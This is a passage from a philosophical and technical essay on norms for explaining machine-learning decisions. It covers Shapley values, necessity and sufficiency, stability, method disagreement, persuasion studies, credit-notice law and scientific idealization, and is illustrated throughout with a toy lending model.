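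Watson and colleagues also doubt that we need counterfactual probabilities, which even an experiment can't determine. This worry is serious for patients, since no doctor can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is much weaker for a deterministic model, because anyone with access can run it twice on the same applicant, with and without the degree. But this test only shows what the model would do with an altered record, and someone who had never gone to college might also be earning less, so it can't show what would have happened to them. The converse measure is still useful for finding how many approvals a factor accounts for, but "coverage" would be a better name for it.

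### Necessity without sufficiency, and the reverse

The pair of savings and a guarantor is necessary for the approval of (1,1,1) but not sufficient, because f refuses (0,1,1). The reverse can happen in a model that outputs 1 if a or b is present. When an input has both, feature a alone is sufficient for that output but not necessary, because removing it leaves the output unchanged. A rationale can therefore get a perfect score on comprehensiveness and the worst possible score on retention, or the other way round.

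*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, describes how the two norms are nevertheless connected when we consider all the minimal sets together. If we list every minimal set of features whose change can alter the output, a minimal sufficient set is a minimal choice of features that includes at least one from every set on the list. The applicant (1,1,1) can lose the loan by losing income, or by losing both savings and the guarantor. To guarantee the approval, we must therefore fix income and either savings or the guarantor. This gives the two minimal sufficient reasons found earlier, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Applying the same construction to them gives back the sets we started with, {income} and {savings, guarantor}.

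It follows that a feature passes the but-for test on its own only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. In a large model, few features are likely to meet that condition. Mothilal and colleagues found that the features LIME and SHAP rank highest are often neither necessary nor sufficient. They tested necessity by changing only that feature and looking for a different output, and sufficiency by holding only that feature fixed and checking whether the output could still change. The top-ranked features did worse on both tests as the number of features in a dataset grew.

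### Counterfactuals as minimal changes

A counterfactual explanation reports one way in which the output depends on the input. The usual method looks for

x* = argmin cost(x, x′) over inputs x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where the cost measures how far x′ is from x. If the cost is the number of changed facts, the answer for (1,1,1) is (0,1,1).

There may be several answers, for example because two changes are equally small. The refused applicant (1,0,0) needs either savings or a guarantor, and each is one change, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either. A change can also be minimal, with no superfluous part, without being the smallest. Losing income alone would reverse the approval of (1,1,1), but so would losing both savings and the guarantor, and neither of those two losses would be enough alone. An applicant who hears only about income might wrongly conclude that savings and the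 guarantor don't matter.

When features take many values, there may also be many ways to change the same features. For example, on census data about income, the counterfactual method DiCE may return both "because you are not 91 and retired" and "because you are not 44 and a teacher". Watson and colleagues, who give this example, would rather report "because of your age and occupation" once, together with the smallest change to those two features.

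### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The but-for test gives no credit to either savings or the guarantor for the approval of (1,1,1), which seems wrong when the lender requires at least one of them. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a condition that avoids this problem by combining necessity and sufficiency. Roughly, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Income and savings together are sufficient for the approval, but income alone is not, so savings are a necessary part of that set. The guarantor qualifies in the same way, as do a and b in the "a or b" model. Lawyers use a similar rule called the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set").

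A sufficient set is subset-minimal if and only if removing any single member would make it insufficient. Minimality therefore requires each member to be necessary relative to the set. A feature meets Mackie's condition if and only if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Researchers who use logic to explain models call such features *relevant*.

Marques-Silva and Huang leave irrelevant features out of explanations because such a feature can take any value without affecting the output, as long as the features in any minimal sufficient set stay fixed. They also show that if a set of changes to an input reverses the decision and includes a change to an irrelevant feature, a smaller set that leaves that feature alone also reverses it. So minimal counterfactuals never include irrelevant features either.

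Minimality matters for comprehensiveness too. If adding facts never lowers an applicant's score, removing more of them never raises it, so the longest rationale always does at least as well on comprehensiveness as any other.

Combining the norms does not remove every odd result. Salmon's man can still cite his wife's birth-control pills whenever taking them is a minimal sufficient reason. The condition also does not rank the facts that meet it. All three facts about (1,1,1) meet it, but most people would want to know that income counted for more.

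### Dividing the credit

Shapley values supply the degrees. They start from a *value function* v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features and represents what the model outputs when only those features are present. With n features in all, feature i gets

φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the difference i makes when it joins S. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies.

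- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the value of all the features together minus the value of none. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls this local accuracy, and other authors call it completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same share.
- *Uninformativeness*: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

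For the lender, v(S) is the output of f when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest are set to the baseline of zero. The three features can be added in six orders, and in each order adding one of them changes the refusal to an approval.

| Order of arrival | Feature that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | Savings |
| Income, guarantor, savings | Guarantor |
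| Savings, income, guarantor | Income |
| Guarantor, income, savings | Income |
| Savings, guarantor, income | Income |
| Guarantor, savings, income | Income |

Income is decisive in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, while savings and the guarantor get 1/6 each. Savings get 1/6 because they are decisive when added after income and before the guarantor, even though removing them from (1,1,1) changes nothing. So these Shapley values are not a graded but-for test. They give credit to exactly the features that meet Mackie's condition, but only because this model is well behaved.

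The axioms determine the shares only after someone has chosen v. Suppose v(S) is the average output when the applicant's facts in S stay fixed and the other facts vary over all eight applicants. Income then gets 11/24, and savings and the guarantor get 1/12 each. These add up to 5/8, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8.

Watson and colleagues prove that such an average v(S) is a probability of sufficiency, the chance that the output stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. A Shapley value is therefore the average gain in sufficiency from adding a feature to the set. For example, income raises the probability from 3/8 to 3/4 if it is added first, and from 1/2 to 1 if savings are already in the set. Watson and colleagues object that the average includes many sets nobody would offer as an explanation. They prefer to identify sufficient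 sets directly, as their LENS method does, and they found that its sets were more sufficient than SHAP's top-ranked features at every size they tried. This is unsurprising, because a ranking of single features can put two substitutes at the top, and the second then adds nothing.

A third value function also averages over the missing features, but only across people who match the applicant on the remaining ones. In the lender's records, income and a job always go together, so learning that someone has a job reveals as much as learning about their income. If the eight recorded combinations are equally common, income and the job get 7/32 each, even though the model never uses the job, and savings and the guarantor get 3/32 each. The uninformativeness axiom still holds, since the job is informative about the output, but it no longer prevents features that the model ignores from getting credit.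 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that this value function and the one that averages over everybody agree only when the features are independent.

Different axioms would also give different shares. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets alone. One of them, the Deegan–Packel index, divides the credit equally among these sets and then equally within each set. Income would then get 1/2, and savings and the guarantor 1/4 each.

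### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang have argued since 2023 that SHAP's definition of importance is flawed, even when computed without error. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) hold that a feature should get zero if it is irrelevant and only then. One of their examples is the rule "(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)". As a lending rule, it would approve people with an income if they have savings, and people without an income if they have a guarantor. It would refuse (1,0,1), someone with an income and a guarantor but no savings. The guarantor is irrelevant to this refusal because the rule uses it only for people without an income. If v averages over all inputs, the guarantor still gets 1/8.

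*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) contains a more damaging example, in which a model has two yes-or-no features and outputs a number.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the input (1,1), x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x2. But the average output is 3/4 when neither feature is fixed and 5/4 when only x2 is fixed. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it second lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant x2 gets 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous models, so the problem doesn't come from sudden jumps in the output.

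The defect also occurs in models that the critics did not design. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines a published decision tree for a medical diagnosis, with inputs such as neck stiffness and seizures. For 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with this defect exist for any number of features that is four or more.

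A defender can reply that the two sides are answering different questions. The Shapley values in the table divide up the gap between this output and the average. Knowing that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so a positive value for x2 is correct as a share of that gap. *Explainability is Not a Game* concedes part of this for a similar classifier, where the irrelevant features determine which other class the model would choose. The article sets this aside because its aim is to explain only the class the model chose.

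This reply explains the 1/4 for x2 better than the 0 for x1. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 always changes the output, by 1/2 in one direction or 3/2 in the other, and x1 scores zero only because its average effects cancel. Anyone who reads the zero as "this feature didn't matter" will be wrong, and the literature encourages that reading. SHAP's popularity is a weaker defence. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that points to SHAP's 34,000 citations and its role in scientific discoveries, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigour. The newsletter article *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research. It objects to refusing to use a method until someone has defined its target perfectly, which it calls "explainability perfectionism".

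The critics still use Shapley values, despite the titles of their papers. Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula and replace the value function with one that is 1 if S is logically sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the lender's applicant (1,1,1), the new scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The correction guarantees that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

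*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so a score guaranteed to be zero for exactly the irrelevant features cannot, in general, be computed quickly. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check sufficiency only on a sample, which may be the training data. If that sample were the lender's records, in which a job and savings always go with approval, the corrected scores would give the job as much credit as income, which is the kind of mistake they were meant to prevent.

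Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, so their report of "essentially no correlation" between the rankings is overstated. For most of the larger datasets, though, the choice of value function changed which features ranked highest.

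### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many models, an attribution need not reveal anything about what the model would do if a feature changed. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms.

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
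- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP satisfies both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns questions about how the output responds when one feature changes within some distance of its current value. For example, someone seeking a different decision may want to know whether raising the feature would raise the output. A hospital may want to know whether the output responds at all to a watermark in its X-rays, which would show that the model relies on it.

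Suppose a user must say whether the output rises or falls with the feature, and sees only the attribution. Take the rising model on which the user's rule does worst, and let Spec be the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises". Let Sens be the probability that it correctly answers "falls" for the falling model on which it does worst. Then, for any rule whatsoever,

Spec + Sens ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0.

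In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to work with models that depend on a single feature. Completeness then fixes that feature's attribution as f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. They leave the model unchanged near x and change it further away until the average takes whatever value they need. For example, let a feature z range from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely in the baseline, and let the input be z = 1/2. The first model outputs z. The second outputs 1 + 3z when z is negative and 1 − z otherwise. Both models output 1/2 at the input and average 0, so the feature gets an attribution of 1/2 in each. But a slight increase in z from 1/2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

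The construction needs a feature with more than a few possible values, a baseline that gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include the bent models. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and attributions do work for them. The result is stronger in one respect than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, whereas here the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

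The theorem describes a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and found the right answers by varying features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than chance on images. The experiments don't show that attributions fail for every trained model, but they do show that the problem also arises in trained models.

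The practical danger is that people use attributions to answer these questions. A Shapley value near zero does not, in general, imply that a feature has no effect. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this inference about certain eligibility criteria and the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

Sarpong and Commey respond to the many disagreements among attribution methods by asking researchers to report their assumptions, such as the value function and the baseline. That is sensible, but this theorem holds even when the user knows the baseline. SHAP satisfies both axioms, contrary to their description of the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The trouble is that satisfying the axioms doesn't help with these questions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result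 for simple functions with correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones. A group score could at least record that the lender's approval depends on savings and the guarantor jointly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, they run the model on randomly altered inputs and answer yes if any output moves by more than a set amount. This test never reports a response when the model ignores the feature, and if the model's slope is bounded, the chance of missing a real response shrinks with every query. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect at least 90% of cases in which changing ten pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The lender's customers need far fewer queries, since running f once, on (1,0,1), shows whether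 a guarantor would help the refused applicant (1,0,0).

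## Stability, intelligibility and fitness for a purpose

*Stability*, which many papers call robustness, is the norm that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Someone who learns why the lender refused them this month, for example, will probably rely on that explanation next month, when they have saved a little more. This is safe only if the explanation would still be much the same.

### Measuring stability

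Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the usual measure. It borrows the Lipschitz constant from calculus, which limits how fast a function can change. For an attribution φ of the input x, in the form that *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives, the measure is

L(x) = max over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

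The double bars stand for distance, so L(x) is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input, among inputs within a distance ε of x. A value of 0 means the explanation is the same for all of these inputs. No value is ideal in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L only to compare methods.

Common explanation methods proved unstable. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to images of handwritten digits, the network's confidence hardly changed, but the explanations changed considerably, and LIME's changed dramatically. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter the explanation. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, and the network gave it the same label with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, yet the heatmaps explaining the two predictions were very different.

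Smoothing can remove some of this instability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous inputs, L can't exceed the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the added noise. Doubling σ halves the bound, but the explanation then averages over a wider neighbourhood and describes the model's behaviour at the input itself less closely.

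### When a true explanation must be unstable

Suppose a second lender requires a guarantor from applicants who earn less than 3,000 a month and savings from everyone else. Two applicants earn 2,990 and 3,010, and both have savings and a guarantor, so the lender approves both. The first would lose the loan without the guarantor, and the second without the savings. The but-for test therefore gives attributions to income, savings and guarantor of (0,0,1) for the first applicant and (0,1,0) for the second.

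These attributions are √2 apart, but the applicants are only 0.02 apart with income in thousands, so L is at least 71. L grows without limit as the two incomes approach the threshold. *ExSum* (2022) uses a similar example, a decision tree that treats the values 2.99 and 3.01 differently, to argue that stability generally conflicts with correctness.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to stay similar when a slight change to the input hardly affects the prediction. Here the prediction doesn't change at all, yet the true explanations differ. An explanation that attributed every prediction equally to savings and the guarantor would be perfectly stable, but it would misreport both results. It might also lead the applicant on 2,990 to think that the savings would make up for losing the guarantor.

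The Explanation Reliability Index has the same problem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations after small changes to x. The constant explanation scores a perfect 1. If half of the small changes move an applicant across the 3,000 line, the true explanation scores about 0.59.

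In experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, methods based on gradients and Shapley values were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, were consistently more stable. This is unsurprising for mutual information, which ignores individual cases and describes how a feature and the output vary together over a whole population. Sengupta and colleagues include it as a reference point, not as an explanation of individual outputs. They present their index as a complement to faithfulness, which seems the right role for it.

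Instability can also reveal a real fault. The index covers retraining, shifts in the data and duplicated information, such as a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The first lender's records contain a duplicate, since a job always goes with an income. If Shapley values average over matching applicants, income's share for (1,1,1) is 11/24 when the records leave out jobs and 7/32 when they include them. The same model is used in both cases, so the change can't reflect anything the model does.

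Schuster and Boge require similar explanations for similar pairs of input and output. They rule out constant explanations by adding a second requirement, that clearly different cases should get different explanations, and they regard a method that fails either requirement as unreliable. The true account of the two applicants fails the first requirement unless the tolerance is very loose. It would be better to require that an explanation change only when the model's grounds change, and always when they do, but checking this takes knowledge of the model that people usually lack.

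Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognise that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its use. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to know every influence on its output, including background noise that matters for one picture but not the next. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures may prefer an explanation limited to the features the model uses consistently, even if that makes the explanation more stable than the model. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise treats the balance between faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity as dependent on the task. *ExSum* counts stability as an aid to understanding, because people find it hard to see a pattern in explanations that keep changing.

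### Disagreement between methods

Two explanation methods can each be stable and still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought that the methods' raw numbers weren't comparable.

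Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. On photographs, the rankings of large patches by LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings of single pixels by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and almost another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements, is based on 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had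 no method, and two proposed measuring something like fidelity.

Researchers have since traced much of the disagreement to differences in what the methods calculate. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, attribute it to how methods treat interactions between features and how they fill in missing features that are correlated with others. One of their examples is the model

f = 3X1X2 + X3 + 2X4,

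where X1 averages 0 and X2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Take an input with X1 = X2 = 1, and average over the features that are missing. A method that adds X1 before any other feature gives it 0, because the effect of X2 averages out. A method that removes X1 from the complete input gives it 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally and gives it 1.5. All three numbers are correct answers to different questions.

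Herbinger and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions where the questions have the same answer. Among inputs with X2 = 1, the interaction is 3X1, and all three methods give X1 a score of 3. This is more useful than averaging the three scores, because the user also learns that the effect of X1 depends on X2.

Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before reporting that two explanation methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output in terms of the same features, with the same baseline and the same way of handling missing features, and each should have run long enough for its sampling error to be small. If the explanations still differ, the disagreement is worth investigating. By this standard, many of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues counted were to be expected.

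Sometimes the explanations differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds persistently different attributions for accurate models of different kinds across 24 datasets. It proves that more data and better training can't remove the gap if the process that generated the data contains an interaction between features. Each attribution may be true of its own model, so the result is a problem mainly for people who read an attribution as a discovery about the world. An equally accurate model of another kind might have led them to a different conclusion.

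Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove them right either, because they can share an error. People can also manipulate explanations to look sound while hiding what the model does.

### What people do with explanations

*Intelligibility* is the norm that the intended audience should be able to understand an explanation well enough to use it, for example to predict the model's next decision. An explanation can be true and stable but still useless to the person who receives it.

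Simpler explanations are not always more intelligible. Kulesza and colleagues, in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). More complete explanations helped people understand how the recommender worked. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. The sample was small, but the result counts against the assumption that leaving out as much as possible serves an audience best.

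Many studies instead measure whether people like an explanation or act on it, but neither shows that the explanation is good. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 people online for *Rethinking Explainable AI* and showed them maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. The participants chose a route, saw an artificial agent's recommendation and explanation, and chose again. The recommended route was usually longer, and the agents had no genuine reason for preferring it.

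| Style of explanation | Times it changed people's choice | Participants who would install the agent in their car |
|---|---|---|
| Long and general, but entirely truthful | Over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery | 18% | 4% |

Only six participants kept their first choice throughout. The two agents that changed the most minds did not have to say anything false, and they were also the most popular.

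For comparison, Masters and colleagues tested an agent that made an equally bad recommendation without an explanation, shown alongside a table ranking the routes by speed. This agent changed people's minds 10.7% of the time. That suggests much of the persuasion came from the explanations, though the table may also have helped people notice the faster route. The participants had little at stake and might have been more careful with a decision about a loan.

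Masters and colleagues advise designers to let users make comparisons for themselves. This seems too strict as a general rule, because anyone who asks why the lender refused them is already asking for a comparison with people it approved. The problem with the second agent was that it chose which routes to leave out.

### Can the audience come before the truth?

Some researchers would still put the audience first. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* proposes "Explanatory AI", systems that tell a professional why a recommendation makes sense instead of how a model computed it. The proposal draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. In one example, a loan officer keeps a list of feature scores for the regulator and uses a generated narrative to explain the decision to the applicant. Such narratives prioritize plausibility in context while "remaining bound by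 fidelity, truthfulness, and domain validity".

The two demands in that sentence are compatible as long as the decision makes sense. But suppose the lender refused someone because of a data-entry error. A story about prudent lending would be plausible and a true account of the decision would not, so no explanation could meet both demands. If the lender tells the plausible story, the applicant never learns of the error, while the regulator has the evidence on file. An audience's needs can reasonably determine which true things to tell it and in what words, but they don't turn a false statement about the model into an explanation of its decision.

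Philosophers of science traditionally require everything in an explanation to be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that black-box models make this impossible in most cases, because even someone with the training data and all the weights can't trace a decision to its causes. He therefore proposes making understanding the goal instead. Some philosophical accounts allow understanding to include falsehoods, either anywhere or only outside the central claims, and scientists do learn from models that are literally false. An approximate surrogate could then give people understanding even if parts of it are false.

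This is partly convincing, because doctors can't be expected to learn what computer scientists know. But the impossibility, like the one Jacovi and Goldberg describe, applies only to full accounts of a model, not to narrower claims, such as that a guarantor would have changed a decision. Páez rejects the older pragmatic theories of explanation because they lack objectivity, so he presumably doesn't want the audience's satisfaction to decide the matter.

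### Letting the purpose choose the norm

A more moderate pragmatism leaves the standard of truth unchanged and also judges an explanation by its purpose. Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), argues that the people who build a system, run it or are subject to its decisions ask different questions and need different kinds of answers. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), define explainability relative to an audience, a context and a purpose.

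This fits much of the evidence. The debugger has reason to accept an unstable explanation. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what would reverse the decision, and a sufficient reason for the decision may not include that. It also explains why no metric is generally accepted.

One objection to judging explanations by their purpose is that the company providing them will often be the one to name the purpose. A lender whose explanations score poorly on one test can then say they were meant for something else. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint that developers of explanation methods already define the property they optimize and then judge rival methods by it, so that benchmarks become "advertisement space". In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, explanations with nearly equal fidelity produced very different levels of trust, so a provider that reported only fidelity could choose whichever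 explanation made the model look best.

Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between honest error and fabrication, in which someone knows a method's limitations and ignores or exploits them. Auditors and regulators may struggle to tell this strategic misuse from a choice of method made in good faith.

Pragmatists can answer that the purpose that matters is the recipient's or the public's, and that Nyrup and Robinson's framework at least brings disputes about purposes into the open, though it doesn't settle them. Their answer works best when someone other than the provider has fixed the purpose in advance, as US law does for refusals of credit.

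### The American credit notice

Since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, an American lender that refuses an application has had to state its "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements the act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons.

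In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much else, and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. The requirement to give accurate reasons remains. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes for the notices. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The second is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors.

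The accuracy rule already excludes some methods. A notice based on Shapley values that average over matching applicants could give "no job" as a reason, even though the toy lender never scores employment. Such a notice would break the rule however well the method met its own standards.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed a four-step procedure for writing the notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

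1. *Group the features.* Related features become one factor that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. *Choose a reference.* This is the profile of an approved applicant, real or constructed.
3. *Divide the difference.* The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the borrower will default.
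4. *Report the largest shares.* The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this as a metric for ranking possible notices, then ask what could justify the metric's reference and its treatment of joint effects.

They find good reasons to use a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, so the standard for approval is the natural comparison. One of the regulation's two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Applicants who want to qualify also need to know how far they are from that mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

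The choice of reference matters even for the toy lender. The table divides the refusal of applicant (0,0,0), who has no income, savings or guarantor, using each of three approved references.

| Reference | Income's share | Savings' share | Guarantor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), comfortably approved | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (1,1,0), just approved | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0,1), just approved | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

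A notice with two reasons cites income and savings if it uses the second reference, and income and a guarantor if it uses the third. Both references score exactly 0.5, the passing mark, so the argument for a nearby reference narrows the choice but does not decide between them. The applicant may never hear about the other route to approval.

How explanations should treat joint effects remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither raises them alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5.

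| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons will cite the late payments and the recent applications, but correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it after reading the notice, which defeats one purpose of the notice.

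Ranking the factors by the last column doesn't always work. Suppose either a short history or high credit use is enough to trigger the whole penalty of 4. Correcting only one of them then changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they contribute more than anything else. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking still has to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what an applicant hears first.

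One possible remedy is to treat the two factors as a single reason, "your short credit history together with your high use of credit". This combined reason would come first in both versions of the example, with a share of 4. The change would be modest, since the procedure already groups related features, but it would give the lender another choice that somebody should check.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a different standard, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible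 explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Both legal systems require an explanation to give the actual basis of the decision, so neither accepts a false account because it is easier to understand. But an American lender can list factors without describing how they counted, while the European court expects the person to learn how the system used their data. The court suggested that a company might do this by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), an American notice could read "no savings" and "no guarantor", which might suggest that both are necessary. An explanation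 of the kind the court suggested would tell the applicant that either savings or a guarantor would have been enough.

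## What scientists may distort when they idealize

Scientists, unlike lenders, may knowingly rely on false assumptions, and often keep them after something more accurate becomes available. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg defines idealization as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Philosophers of science disagree about which distortions are legitimate and what the falsehood itself contributes.

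### Omission, approximation and error

Sullivan uses the map of the London Underground to show how distortion differs from omission. The map idealizes the tunnels by drawing the lines as neat and mostly straight, which the real tunnels rarely are. It also leaves out most of the streets, but this omission is not an idealization, because it leads nobody to believe anything false about streets.

An approximation is close to the truth, as 3.14 is close to π, while an idealization need not be close to anything true. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Angela Potochnik distinguishes the false assumption from the model scientists build with it. The assumption that gas molecules exert no forces on one another is an idealization and is false of every real gas, but the law physicists derive from it is approximately true of many gases.

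An error is a falsehood that somebody believes. A physicist who thinks molecules exert no forces is mistaken, while one who pretends they don't in order to simplify a derivation is idealizing. Potochnik's definition of idealization is a little wider than Weisberg's, since it includes assumptions that scientists make without caring whether they are true. Others use the word more loosely. *Deidealization*, an article on economic models, describes idealized models as inexact, partial, inaccurate or distorted, which also covers omission and approximation.

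### The ideal gas law

Most of the argument about idealization concerns one example, which Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, call the front line of the debate. The ideal gas law is

PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out a standard derivation.

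1. *List the states.* The partition function Z = Σ e^(−E/kT) adds up one term for every state that the gas could be in, where E is the energy of that state.
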